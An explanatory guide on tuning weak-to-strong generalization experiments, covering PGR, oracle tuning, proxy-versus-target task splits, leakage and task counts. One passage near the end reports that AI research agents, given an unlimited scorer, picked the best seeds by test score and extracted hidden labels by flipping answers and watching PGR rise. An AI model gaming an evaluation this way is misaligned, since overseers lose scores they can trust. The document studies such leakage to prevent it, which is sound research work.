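# Tuning weak-to-strong experiments on labeled proxy tasks and testing them on held-out tasks

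## What is a weak-to-strong experiment, and why is tuning it a problem?

In a weak-to-strong experiment, a capable model learns a task from labels that a less capable model produced. Researchers cannot yet directly test how people might supervise AI systems whose work they are unable to check, so they use these experiments to study the question. Much of today's supervision relies on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used way of training chatbots, people compare a model's answers and training reinforces the kind they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a superhuman model wrote a million lines of intricate code, raters often could not tell whether it was good, and their feedback would contain mistakes.

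Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed an analogy that researchers can test now. A small model stands in for the human, and a large model trained on the small model's labels stands in for the superhuman system. The team, then at OpenAI, had a reason to expect the large model to do more than imitate the small one. Pretraining on a large amount of text may already have given the large model a good representation of the task. The labels then only have to bring out that representation, and flawed labels might be enough for that.

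### The three training runs

The experimenter takes a task whose correct labels are known (its ground truth) and trains three models.

1. The **weak supervisor** is a small pretrained model. The experimenter fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further on this one task, using ground truth for part of the data. It then predicts labels for another part. These predictions are the weak labels, and some of them are wrong.
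2. The **strong student** is a larger pretrained model, fine-tuned on the weak labels alone.
3. The **strong ceiling** is another copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on ground truth. It estimates what the student could have done with good supervision.

All three models then answer the same test questions, and the experimenter scores their answers against ground truth. Burns and colleagues did this with models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The "NLP tasks" (for natural language processing) were 22 public language datasets recast as yes-or-no questions. The other two kinds were chess puzzles and reward modeling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers a human rater preferred.

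Their summary measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0. PGR is more sensitive to small changes in the student's accuracy when the supervisor and the ceiling are close. With the 20-point gap here, one point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05, but if the ceiling were 64%, it would change PGR by 0.25.

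With plain fine-tuning on labels from a GPT-2-level model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on NLP tasks and roughly a tenth on reward modeling. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, later repeated the experiment with newer models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student, and found positive PGR on all 21 datasets where the models' performance could differ.

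### Settings, and the data used to choose them

Each of these training runs depends on choices that training does not make by itself. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, uses the word "hyperparameter" for anything we can control in order to affect learning. We will call these "settings" for short. They include the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, and the point at which training stops. Weak-to-strong methods add more settings. One method adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels, and someone has to choose the term's weight. Another discards labels the supervisor was unsure about, and someone has to choose the cutoff.

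These choices can determine which method appears better. In *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) describe a 2015 comparison of methods for classifying product reviews as positive or negative. Logistic regression, a simple and old technique, reached 91.56% accuracy after careful tuning, while a convolutional neural network, a much more complex model, reached 91.58%. If only the network had been tuned, it would have looked clearly better.

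There is usually no formula for the best setting, so the researcher trains a model with each candidate and compares the scores. The scores typically come from a validation set, a separate batch of labeled examples kept for making choices. The training data is unsuitable because a model can memorize it. If the researcher picks the setting that scores best on the test data, the winning score is partly luck and no longer estimates performance on new examples.

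That answer assumes correct validation labels. A person supervising a superhuman model would not have them, so in a faithful experiment the validation labels also come from the weak supervisor. EleutherAI, for example, used ground-truth labels to train the supervisor and score the final test, but used the weak supervisor's predictions as labels in the student's training and validation sets.

Choosing by such a validation set means choosing the student that agrees most with its supervisor. The example above shows where that leads. Take a yes-or-no task, keep the supervisor at 60%, and let three settings produce three students (the numbers are invented for illustration):

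| Student | Right where the supervisor is right | Right where the supervisor is wrong | Accuracy on ground truth | PGR | Agreement with weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitator | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0 | 100% |
| Partial improver | 90% | 45% | 72% | 0.6 | 76% |
| Match for the ceiling | 90% | 65% | 80% | 1 | 68% |

A researcher who sees only the last column picks the first row, which is the worst of the three. A little algebra shows why. Let *w* be the supervisor's accuracy, *a* the student's accuracy on examples the supervisor got right, and *b* its accuracy on examples the supervisor got wrong. Then

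$$\text{accuracy} = wa + (1-w)b, \qquad \text{agreement} = wa + (1-w)(1-b).$$

The first term is the same in both, so weak validation labels are useful for detecting a setting under which the student fails to learn the task at all. But the second term is reversed, so every supervisor error that the student corrects raises its accuracy and lowers its validation score.

Real students do tend to imitate their supervisors. Burns and colleagues found that students trained with plain fine-tuning agreed with their supervisors at consistently high rates, often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. Agreement can exceed accuracy only if the student copies some of the supervisor's errors.

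This problem is worse than ordinary label noise, where flawed validation labels can work well. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that a noisy validation set is reliable if the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class and the correct label remains the most common one within each class. For example, if every photograph of a cat has the same 20% chance of being labeled "dog", nothing in the image indicates whether its label is wrong. No model can then learn to reproduce the errors, and the model that scores highest on the noisy labels is the one that is right most often. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) uses this idea to decide when to end training, stopping when accuracy on held-out noisy labels begins to fall.

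A weak supervisor does not meet the first of these conditions. It computes its answers from the input, so its errors also depend on the input, and a capable student can learn the pattern. In the table, a perfectly accurate model would agree with the weak labels only 60% of the time. No model could exceed that rate under the theorem's conditions, but the imitator agrees with the weak labels 100% of the time.

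### How much the missing labels are worth

The damage is clearest to measure at the stopping point. As a strong student trains on weak labels, it may first learn the task and only later the supervisor's mistakes. When the supervisor was far weaker than the student, Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy on ground truth rise and then start to drop well before the student had finished one pass through the training data. The student was overfitting to the supervisor. This differs from classic overfitting, in which a model memorizes individual examples over repeated passes, because the student had seen each example at most once. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy typically kept rising until the end of training.

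A later paper, *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reproduces this curve in simpler, synthetic simulations. Over 2,000 training steps, a well-initialized student's error quickly fell below its supervisor's, levelled off, and then slowly rose back toward the supervisor's level. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that a student that stops early can beat its supervisor when data are abundant, but finds that with a finite training set the gain does not strictly require early stopping.

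Burns and colleagues used the test task's ground truth to choose the best point to stop training, so that they could measure how much knowing that point would help. This is oracle tuning, which means choosing settings using the answers that the experiment is supposed to withhold. The figures below are 2023 results for GPT-4-family models.

| Task | Stopping by ground truth, compared with | Gain in PGR |
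|---|---|---|
| NLP tasks | the end of training | about 15 points |
| NLP tasks | stopping by weak labels | about 10 points |
| Reward modeling | the end of training | about 5 points |

A PGR point is 0.01. On the NLP tasks, stopping by weak labels gained roughly 5 of the 15 points. This fits the algebra, in which agreement with the supervisor is a usable guide for part of the way. The 5 points on reward modeling are substantial relative to the 10 or so that plain fine-tuning recovered there.

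Burns and colleagues wrote that using ground truth to decide when to stop training "cheats" and is not a valid method. They reported the results to show how much a better stopping rule might gain. In their ordinary runs, they used weak labels to decide when to stop for NLP and did not stop early for chess or reward modeling. They also noted that the best accuracies may be slightly overstated, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be a lucky one. Most of the gain is probably still real, in that the student answers more questions correctly at its peak than at the end of training. But a supervisor without ground truth would not have known to stop at the peak.

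Oracle tuning can also distort comparisons between methods, because some methods benefit from it more than others. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, switching from weak-label stopping to ground-truth stopping added about 15 PGR points under plain fine-tuning, but only about 5 with the added confidence term, which already limits how much the student imitates the supervisor. A study that used ground-truth stopping for both methods would therefore shrink the measured advantage of the confidence term by about 10 points, and readers might conclude that the term barely helps.

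Reporting the best test score is common in neighboring fields. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) notes that most studies of label noise report either the best test accuracy during training or the average over the last few passes, and that neither reflects how a practitioner would have to select a model.

Using test data to decide when to stop training seems to inflate results less in ordinary supervised learning. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared a correct procedure with the same procedure after one deliberate leak of test information, across 2,047 datasets. Stopping training based on the test data raised AUC by 0.008 on average, and the effect was positive in 76% of the datasets. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so a change in AUC is not directly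 comparable to a change in PGR. PGR also magnifies small differences because it divides by the gap between two models. If AUC behaved like accuracy and the gap were 20 points, 0.008 would be about 4 PGR points, which is well short of 10 or 15 but not negligible. The study used tabular data with yes-or-no outcomes and excluded neural networks, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

The same study gives some idea of what happens when a researcher tunes more than the stopping point. Picking the best of five model configurations by test score raised AUC by 0.022 on average, and picking the best of ten raised it by 0.040. Part of that increase comes from choosing a model that really is better, because Roth compared the winner with a configuration drawn at random. Still, the apparent gain grows with the number of attempts, and attempts have become easy to make. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment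 Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the model Claude worked on a weak-to-strong problem for 800 cumulative hours and could obtain a PGR score for each idea they tried. They reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers who had a week to tune earlier methods. Computing a PGR score requires ground truth, so each score gave the search information that the supervisor of a superhuman model would lack.

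An experimenter can avoid this by choosing the settings on proxy tasks, which are other tasks whose ground truth they may use, and freezing those settings before training a student on the target task. They then use the target task's ground truth only to score the result.

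## How does one tune on some tasks and test on others?

Suppose a team has a new weak-to-strong method and a dozen tasks with known answers, and wants to estimate how well the method would work on a task whose answers nobody knows.

1. Before training anything, divide the tasks into proxy tasks and target tasks, and keep closely related datasets on the same side. The 22 language datasets that Burns and colleagues used include four from a single ethics benchmark. A team that tuned on three of these and tested on the fourth would learn little about unfamiliar tasks.
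2. Lock away the target tasks' ground truth. Someone still needs it to train the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling. A colleague or a script outside the tuning effort can do that and give the team only the inputs and the weak labels.
3. List the candidate settings and the rule for choosing among them.
4. For each candidate, train a student on the weak labels of each proxy task.
5. Score every student against the proxy task's ground truth.
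6. Average each candidate's scores over the proxy tasks and pick the candidate with the highest average.
7. Freeze that candidate, along with every other choice that could affect the result.
8. Train a student once on each target task with the frozen settings and hand in its predictions. Only then unlock the labels and compute the score.

The students in step 4 train on weak labels even though the team has better ones. Settings such as the weight on the confidence term are meant to handle the supervisor's errors, so tuning them with correct training labels would select values suited to training without those errors.

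In symbols, let Λ be the list of candidates, *P* the set of proxy tasks, and *S*ₜ(λ) the PGR of a student trained on task *t* with setting λ. The frozen setting is

$$\hat{\lambda} = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \; \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{t \in P} S_t(\lambda).$$

The transfer loss on a target task *u* is the score the team gives up by using this setting instead of the best one for that task:

$$\text{transfer loss}_u = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} S_u(\lambda) - S_u(\hat{\lambda}).$$

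*Tunability* (Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl, 2018) uses equivalent formulas for ordinary machine learning, with prediction error in place of PGR. It defines an algorithm's best default as the setting with the lowest average error over many datasets. The paper's "tunability" is the further reduction in error from tuning on a single dataset.

To compute the transfer loss, the team has to train a student on the target task with every candidate, which it should do after recording the frozen score. The measured loss will tend to be slightly too large, because the best score is usually partly due to luck.

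A small transfer loss can also be meaningless. If the list contains only one candidate, the loss is always zero, however badly the student does, so readers need the score as well as the loss. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) explains that a narrow list may leave out every good setting, while a wide one makes the best setting harder to find on a fixed computing budget.

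Averaging across tasks is a problem because a one-point gain may mean different things on different tasks. Probst and colleagues suggest subtracting a simple baseline's result from each score and dividing by the distance from that baseline to the best achievable result. PGR already does this, but it is very sensitive when the supervisor and the ceiling are close, so one task with a small gap can largely determine the average. A team can guard against this by using the median, or by excluding tasks whose gap falls below a threshold set in advance.

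The ceiling needs a fixed training recipe too. In the earlier case, the supervisor scored 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, for a PGR of 0.6. If poor settings lowered the ceiling to 76%, PGR would rise to 12/16 = 0.75 even though the student had not improved.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team is choosing between weights of 0 (plain fine-tuning), 0.5 and 0.75 for the confidence term. It has three proxy tasks, A, B and C, and one target task, D. The entries are PGR.

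| Weight | Proxy A | Proxy B | Proxy C | Mean of A, B and C | Target D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 | **0.40** | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Before unlocking D's labels, the team knows everything in the table except the last column. The weight 0.5 has the highest mean, so the team freezes it and trains a student on D, which scores 0.40. The team then runs the other two weights on D and finds that a weight of 0.75 would have scored 0.55. The transfer loss is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15. If D's supervisor and ceiling were 20 points of accuracy apart, this loss would equal 3 points.

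Whether 0.15 is a lot depends on what the team would have done without proxy tasks. It would probably have picked the student that agreed most with D's weak labels. If that was the student with weight 0, which is plausible because the confidence term encourages disagreement with the supervisor, the team would have scored 0.25. Oracle tuning scores 0.55, so the frozen setting recovers (0.40 − 0.25)/(0.55 − 0.25), or half, of the difference.

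The team lost the other half because no single weight is best on all its tasks. A weight of 0.75 is the best choice on A and D, but on C it leaves the student worse than its supervisor. Choosing the weight by the mean leads to a compromise that is never disastrous but is sometimes well short of the best.

*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses a fixed split of this kind in image classification. It considers four values for each of two weights and picks a combination by validation accuracy on PACS, a collection of photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. It then keeps that combination for all other datasets and model architectures, even where tuning on the dataset itself might have improved accuracy slightly. PACS is only one dataset, though, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that the success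 of choosing settings on an outside dataset depends on how closely the datasets are related.

### Forecasting the loss by leaving tasks out

Before unlocking D's labels, the team could make a rough estimate of how far the frozen weight will fall short on D by averaging its shortfalls on the proxy tasks. These are 0.20 on A and zero on B and C, for a mean of 0.07. This estimate is too optimistic because the team chose the weight using the same three tasks.

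Leave-one-task-out cross-validation gives a fairer forecast. The team sets aside task A, chooses a weight using only B and C, and checks how well that weight works on A. It then repeats the process with B set aside, and again with C.

| Task left out | Mean PGR on the other two (weights 0, 0.5, 0.75) | Weight chosen | Score on the task left out | Best score on it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
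| A | 0.275, 0.350, 0.175 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.250, 0.375, 0.325 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| C | 0.325, 0.475, 0.550 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The mean loss is 0.17, close to the 0.15 that the team later measures on D. A match this close is partly luck, since there are only three tasks and their losses range from 0 to 0.30.

The last row shows that if the team had tuned without C, it would have frozen the weight at 0.75 and done badly on C, which the simple check missed. Leave-one-task-out tests the whole procedure for choosing a weight, including whether a slightly different set of proxy tasks would have led to a different choice.

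Studies of ordinary machine learning also tune on some datasets and test on others. *Learning Multiple Defaults for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) derives default settings from all but one of its datasets (up to 100) and tests them on the one left out. Probst and colleagues hold out a tenth of their 38 datasets at a time. For the elastic net, a type of linear model, the average loss from using a shared default was 0.024 AUC when the default was tested on the datasets it came from and 0.037 when it was tested on other datasets. Testing on the same datasets therefore understated the loss by about a third.

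In a weak-to-strong experiment, this forecast requires no extra training, because each student learns a single task and the first table already contains every score used in the second. In domain generalization, researchers train one model on several kinds of data, such as photos and cartoons, and test it on a kind it has not seen, so they have to train the model again for each domain they leave out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do this to choose settings, picking those with the best average accuracy on the left-out domains. They note that this assumes the training and test domains are all drawn from one larger population of domains. The forecast for D relies on the same assumption about tasks. If D differs systematically from A, B and C, the loss could be much larger than 0.17.

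Leave-one-task-out chooses the weight for each task without using that task's scores, but the researchers have still seen the scores on A, B and C while designing the method. It therefore cannot replace a locked target task. A team with enough tasks can use leave-one-task-out on the proxy tasks to forecast performance on the target tasks, and keep the target tasks separate for the final result.

### Freezing a rule instead of a number

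In the example, no single weight is best for every task, so the team might do better with a rule that picks the weight from some feature of the task. Suppose the student is far larger than the supervisor on A and D but closer to it in size on B and C. The rule "0.75 for a large difference in size, 0.5 otherwise" would then have no transfer loss on D. Burns and colleagues used a simple rule of this type, in which the weight rose to 0.75 for their largest students and to 0.5 for all others.

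Such rules are common in ordinary machine learning. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, considers only some of the input variables at each split, and a popular default for how many is the square root of the total. *Meta-Learning for Symbolic Hyperparameter Defaults* (2021) describes how to learn such formulas from results on many datasets. The formulas should use features that are easy to compute, such as the number of variables.

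A weak-to-strong rule is more restricted, because it can use only features that the team can compute without the target task's ground truth. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of weak labels in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, and stopped helping once they reached about 70% to 80%. A team could not apply this finding as a rule that filters labels whenever the supervisor's accuracy is below 70%, because measuring that accuracy on a target task requires the answers. The rule could use the supervisor's average confidence instead, since Burns and colleagues found that confidence usually matched accuracy well. The team would then be assuming that the match holds on the target task, which it could not check.

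Rules also need more proxy tasks than single numbers do. With three tasks, it is easy to find a feature that separates A from B and C by chance. A team can check for this by leaving out each task in turn and deriving the rule again from the rest. The rule here would fail that check because, without A, both remaining tasks favor 0.5, and the team would have no reason to derive a rule that ever picks 0.75.

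### What to freeze besides the numbers

A team could freeze its learning rate and confidence weight and still tune on the target task through choices it does not think of as settings. Sauer and colleagues show how easily this happens with preprocessing, the steps that prepare data for a learning algorithm. Researchers often try several ways of handling missing values or outliers without regarding this as tuning, so they neither report it nor allow for it in the evaluation. As an example, Sauer and colleagues took five preprocessing decisions from a German study of palliative care costs. Each decision had two or four options that the project had considered reasonable, which makes at least 32 versions of the pipeline before counting the algorithm's own settings.

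The first thing to specify in a weak-to-strong experiment is the method, including the exact loss function and any filtering of labels. The team must be able to apply the stopping rule without ground truth, as with "stop after half a pass through the data" or "stop when agreement with held-out weak labels peaks". A fraction of a pass usually makes more sense than a number of steps, because datasets differ in size.

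Prompts and input formats are easy to overlook because each task seems to need its own. If researchers rewrite the prompt for a target task until the score improves, they have tuned the prompt on that task. To avoid this, they can use a fixed template or have someone write the target prompts before any target scores exist.

A random seed determines the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples, and some seeds produce better students than others. The team should therefore specify its seeds in advance and report the average over all of them. Testing "once on each target task" then means testing once per seed on each task.

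Assumptions about class balance can bring in ground truth unnoticed. The confidence term that Burns and colleagues used turns the student's own predictions into yes-or-no labels, with a cutoff set so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". Half was the right share because they had balanced the datasets by randomly dropping examples from any class that made up more than 55% of the total until the classes were equal. This requires the correct labels, which the supervisor of a superhuman model would not have. The cutoff made little difference for most models and datasets but helped significantly in a few. For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the share from the weak model's predictions. A team following the protocol would freeze that estimation procedure rather than a share of one half.

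The measure of success belongs on the list too. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts do. When the task is to predict the number of shares, the model explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could report only the first. The equivalent in a weak-to-strong study would be choosing between mean and median PGR after seeing which looks better.

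A team can check whether it has frozen enough by asking whether a stranger could carry out the target run from its written instructions alone. Tuning by hand tends to fail this test. Sauer and colleagues observe that people who tune by hand often cannot repeat the process, since they may not remember what they tried. Hand tuning also rules out an honest leave-one-task-out forecast, because the researcher would have to forget the left-out task and tune again from the start.

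### How target labels leak through research decisions

Suppose the team follows all eight steps, and the method does poorly on two of its five target tasks. The researchers work out why, redesign the loss function, tune the new version on the proxy tasks and run it on the target tasks again. Although they chose the new version's settings using only the proxy tasks, they redesigned the method because of the first version's target scores. After ten such rounds, the target tasks have become proxy tasks, and the final score overestimates how well the method will do on new tasks.

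The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) compares model development to a closed physical system that no information about the test domain may enter. It lists four ways this information gets in: researchers choose settings using labeled test examples, choose them after looking at test examples, train on unlabeled test examples, or adjust their method in response to published test scores.

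A weak-to-strong experiment needs a slightly different boundary between tuning and test tasks. The student has to train on the target task's inputs, which is legitimate because a real supervisor would have them too. It is riskier for the researcher to read those inputs. A researcher who reads a product review can usually tell whether it is positive, so on today's tasks reading an example is almost the same as seeing its label. The supervisor of a superhuman model would learn much less from reading an example.

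The textbook's case study is the paper *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, which tests ways of suppressing some of a model's features during training. The baseline averaged 79.94% accuracy on the held-out image styles of PACS, and the three variants averaged 81.05%, 82.03% and 82.91%. Mucsányi and colleagues object that the paper used these held-out scores to choose the winning variant. The winner may well be better on PACS, but the scores are weaker evidence that it would be better elsewhere.

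This can happen even when the labels are hidden. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the study in which Anthropic had nine copies of Claude search for better methods. They removed the training and test labels from the environment in which the agents worked. The agents could send predictions to a remote scorer as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time, so the test set was in effect a validation set. Some agents trained models with many seeds, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation. Agents also extracted labels directly for the five questions they were least sure of, by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the PGR went up.

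Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed such tricks only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the resulting methods on math and coding tasks not used in the search. One method worked on both. The other worked on math but failed on code, apparently because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse on code. These results are good evidence about whether the methods transfer, but they don't measure transfer loss, because the researchers allowed the settings to be retuned on each task and ruled out only changes to the method.

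Preregistration, in which researchers record their plan before they see results, is one way to limit leaks. Hofman and colleagues propose a form in two parts. Before training, researchers state the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. Before testing, they state the final method, settings, seeds and computing budget, any changes to the plan, and whether they have already accessed the test data. In the protocol here, the first part would come after step 3 and the second at step 7.

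Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the form to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. One student had registered a plan to fill in missing values with the mean, later decided that the most common value would be better, and kept to the plan anyway. But when the students were asked what they would do if the test accuracy was disappointing, three described steps that involved going back to the test data. Six interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but they suggest that a form will not stop people from reusing test data, although it makes the reuse easier for readers to notice.

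A stricter rule is to allow only one submission. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest using a test set about once per paper. This limits how much one team can learn from the test set, but a whole field can still learn from it when every paper uses the same tasks, so they also recommend replacing benchmarks from time to time.

The scorer can also return less information. Mucsányi and colleagues mention servers that show only how submissions rank, and scorers that add random noise to the accuracy they report. As a rough comparison, an exact score on 1,000 questions can take 1,001 values, so it carries up to about 10 bits of information about the labels. A ranking that shows only whether a submission beat the previous one carries at most 1 bit.

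If a method fails on the target tasks, a team can use the scores to redesign it, then move those tasks to the proxy set and test the new version on fresh ones. This requires tasks in reserve, which is a good reason not to use every available task in the first test.

### What a paper should report

A paper should name the proxy and target tasks, explain how and when the team divided them, and state how many times anyone computed a score on the target tasks. That count matters most when it is greater than one. For example, Burns and colleagues disclose that they compared student models with ground truth many times while developing their methods, but kept about half of the language tasks and their largest model out of this process.

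The paper should also give the search budget for each method, including baselines. Otherwise extra tuning alone could make the new method look better, as in the earlier comparison of review classifiers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave each algorithm 20 random combinations of settings for each test domain. They repeated the entire study three times, with new random choices throughout, so that their error bars would include chance variation in the search. This took 45,900 trained networks. Few weak-to-strong teams could do that many runs with large models, but any team can count its runs, including those it did by hand.

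Papers should report frozen and oracle scores side by side, preferably with the score from weak-label validation. In the worked example these are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.25. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and that researchers should label oracle results clearly and limit the access to test data used to produce them. They limited their own oracle selection to 20 combinations of settings, each checked only at the end of training. Papers should state this limit, because the best of 100 candidates will usually look better than the best of three. Comparing one method's oracle score with another's frozen score is unfair.

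Finally, the paper should list the accuracies of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling on every target task. Readers can then recompute PGR and see which values depend on a very small gap between supervisor and ceiling. They can also find failures that don't show in an average. In the example, a weight of 0.75 gives a respectable mean PGR of 0.35 on the proxy tasks, even though the student did worse than its supervisor on one of them.

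## How many tuning tasks are enough?

A couple of dozen unrelated tasks can be enough to distinguish a few settings whose effects differ widely, but choosing between settings with similar effects may take hundreds. The number of labeled examples per task matters much less. With 10,000 test questions from one task, a team can measure a student's accuracy on that task to within about a percentage point, but it would learn almost nothing about other tasks from another 10,000.

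Setlur, Li and Smith measured this effect in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*. They studied few-shot image classification, where a model learns to tell several kinds of object apart from a handful of pictures of each. Many benchmarks in that field build all their test problems from 20 kinds of object. Setlur and colleagues took two methods whose accuracies differed by half a point over 120 kinds and compared them on repeated random draws of 20 kinds. The worse method scored higher in 15% of draws. Each comparison used 20,000 test problems, but these reused the same 20 kinds, so they could not make up for an unlucky draw. In ordinary image classification, where only the test images varied, a half-point difference reversed in 3% of draws. In a larger pool of 552 kinds, reversals fell from 20% of draws when testing on 20 kinds to none in 100 draws when testing on 160.

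### Two parts of the transfer loss

Imagine that the proxy and target tasks all come from one large pool. Let μ(λ) be the average score of setting λ over the whole pool, and let λ* be the setting with the highest average. The team does not know λ*. It freezes λ̂, the setting that did best on its *K* proxy tasks. Its expected transfer loss on a new task *u* is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_{\lambda} S_u(\lambda)\Big] - \mu(\lambda^*)}_{\text{sharing cost}} \; + \; \underbrace{\mu(\lambda^*) - \mu(\hat{\lambda})}_{\text{selection error}}.$$

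A team that uses one setting for every task can lose performance even if it picks the best such setting, and it loses more if it picks a worse one. Tuning on more proxy tasks reduces only the loss from picking a worse setting. To reduce the loss from sharing one setting across tasks, the team needs a rule that adapts the setting to the task.

The results of Probst and colleagues give a rough idea of how large selection error and the loss from sharing one setting are in ordinary machine learning. A shared default's loss on held-out datasets includes both, while its loss on the datasets used to choose it tends to be slightly below the loss from sharing alone. For support vector machines, a standard classification method, the loss was 0.048 AUC on held-out datasets and 0.042 on the datasets used to choose the default. Using more datasets could therefore have reduced the loss by only about 0.006,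 and the rest came from sharing. For the elastic net, the figures given earlier suggest that selection error could be up to about a third of the loss.

### A guarantee for the selection error

A short argument limits the selection error without any assumption about how the scores vary, as long as they lie between 0 and 1 and the team draws its *K* tasks independently from the pool. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far the average on those tasks, written μ̂(λ), can stray from the pool average:

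$$P\big(|\hat{\mu}(\lambda) - \mu(\lambda)| > t\big) \le 2e^{-2Kt^2}.$$

With *M* candidates, the chance that at least one of them strays this far is at most *M* times as large. (This step is called a union bound.) Setting the total to a small probability δ and solving for *t* gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2K}}.$$

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every average is within *t* of its true value. At worst, the best setting looks *t* too bad and the chosen one *t* too good, so

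$$\mu(\lambda^*) - \mu(\hat{\lambda}) \le 2t.$$

For δ = 0.05, the limits are:

| Proxy tasks | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.22 | 1.44 |
| 22 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

With eight tasks, the guarantee rules out nothing, because two scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1 anyway. It rules out almost nothing even with 22 tasks, the number of language datasets Burns and colleagues used.

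Adding candidates raises the limit only slightly because *M* appears inside a logarithm. Halving the limit takes four times as many tasks. But *M* has to count every version the team tried, including the informal preprocessing experiments that Sauer and colleagues warn about.

*Beyond Foundation Models* (Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko, 2026) proves a similar bound for choosing a set of configurations. It also tests how performance grows with the number of tasks by fitting thousands of configurations of standard models to as many as 4,000 synthetic datasets. The results closely matched a curve in which the shortfall shrinks as 1/√*K*, and performance tended to flatten above about 1,000 datasets.

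### Why fewer tasks often suffice

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which a setting scores 0 on some tasks and 1 on others. Real scores usually vary less. The team also compares its settings on the same tasks, so a task that is hard for every setting doesn't favor any of them, and only the variation in the difference between their scores matters.

Suppose that difference has a standard deviation of 0.25 PGR across tasks, as it does between the two larger weights in the earlier invented example. Its average over *K* tasks then has a standard error of 0.25/√*K*. A setting that is truly 0.1 worse will look better about 2% of the time with 25 tasks and about 13% with eight. If it is only 0.05 worse, getting the error rate down to the same 2% takes 100 tasks. Under the general bound, guaranteeing a selection error below 0.1 with ten candidates takes about 1,200 tasks.

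The union bound also doesn't account for similarity between candidates. Neighboring learning rates usually produce similar students, so trying ten of them gives fewer than ten separate chances to be misled, and choosing a neighbor of the best one lowers performance only slightly.

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) provide a check on real data in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They used 57 datasets to compare ten algorithms that learn to control robots and other simulated bodies from recorded behavior. They then drew smaller sets of datasets at random and recorded how often an algorithm other than the overall winner came first by both of their summary measures. This happened in 24.7% of draws with 10 datasets, 15.5% with 20 and about 10% with 25. These rates probably understate the risk, because each small set is part of the full set used to pick the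 overall winner. But the leading algorithms often had similar scores, so choosing the wrong one among them may reduce performance only slightly.

### Where the guarantee fails

If the target tasks come from a different pool than the proxy tasks, adding proxy tasks brings the team closer to the best setting for the proxy pool, not the target pool. Chistyakov and colleagues therefore include a mismatch term in their bound, which no number of tasks reduces. Setlur and colleagues measured this kind of loss when they used one group of object classes to choose which saved version of a model to keep, then tested that version on another group. On one benchmark, the loss was between 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points, depending on the method, while the methods' best results often differed by less than 1.5 points.

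The guarantee also fails if the team counts related datasets as separate draws. In *Better by Default*, Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024) tuned default settings on 118 tabular datasets, but these formed only 72 groups because some were variants of each other, such as the same table with a different column to predict. They weighted each dataset by the inverse of its group's size, so that each group counted once. If the four ethics datasets in the 22-dataset language collection are treated as one group, the collection has 19 groups.

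### How to combine PGR across tasks

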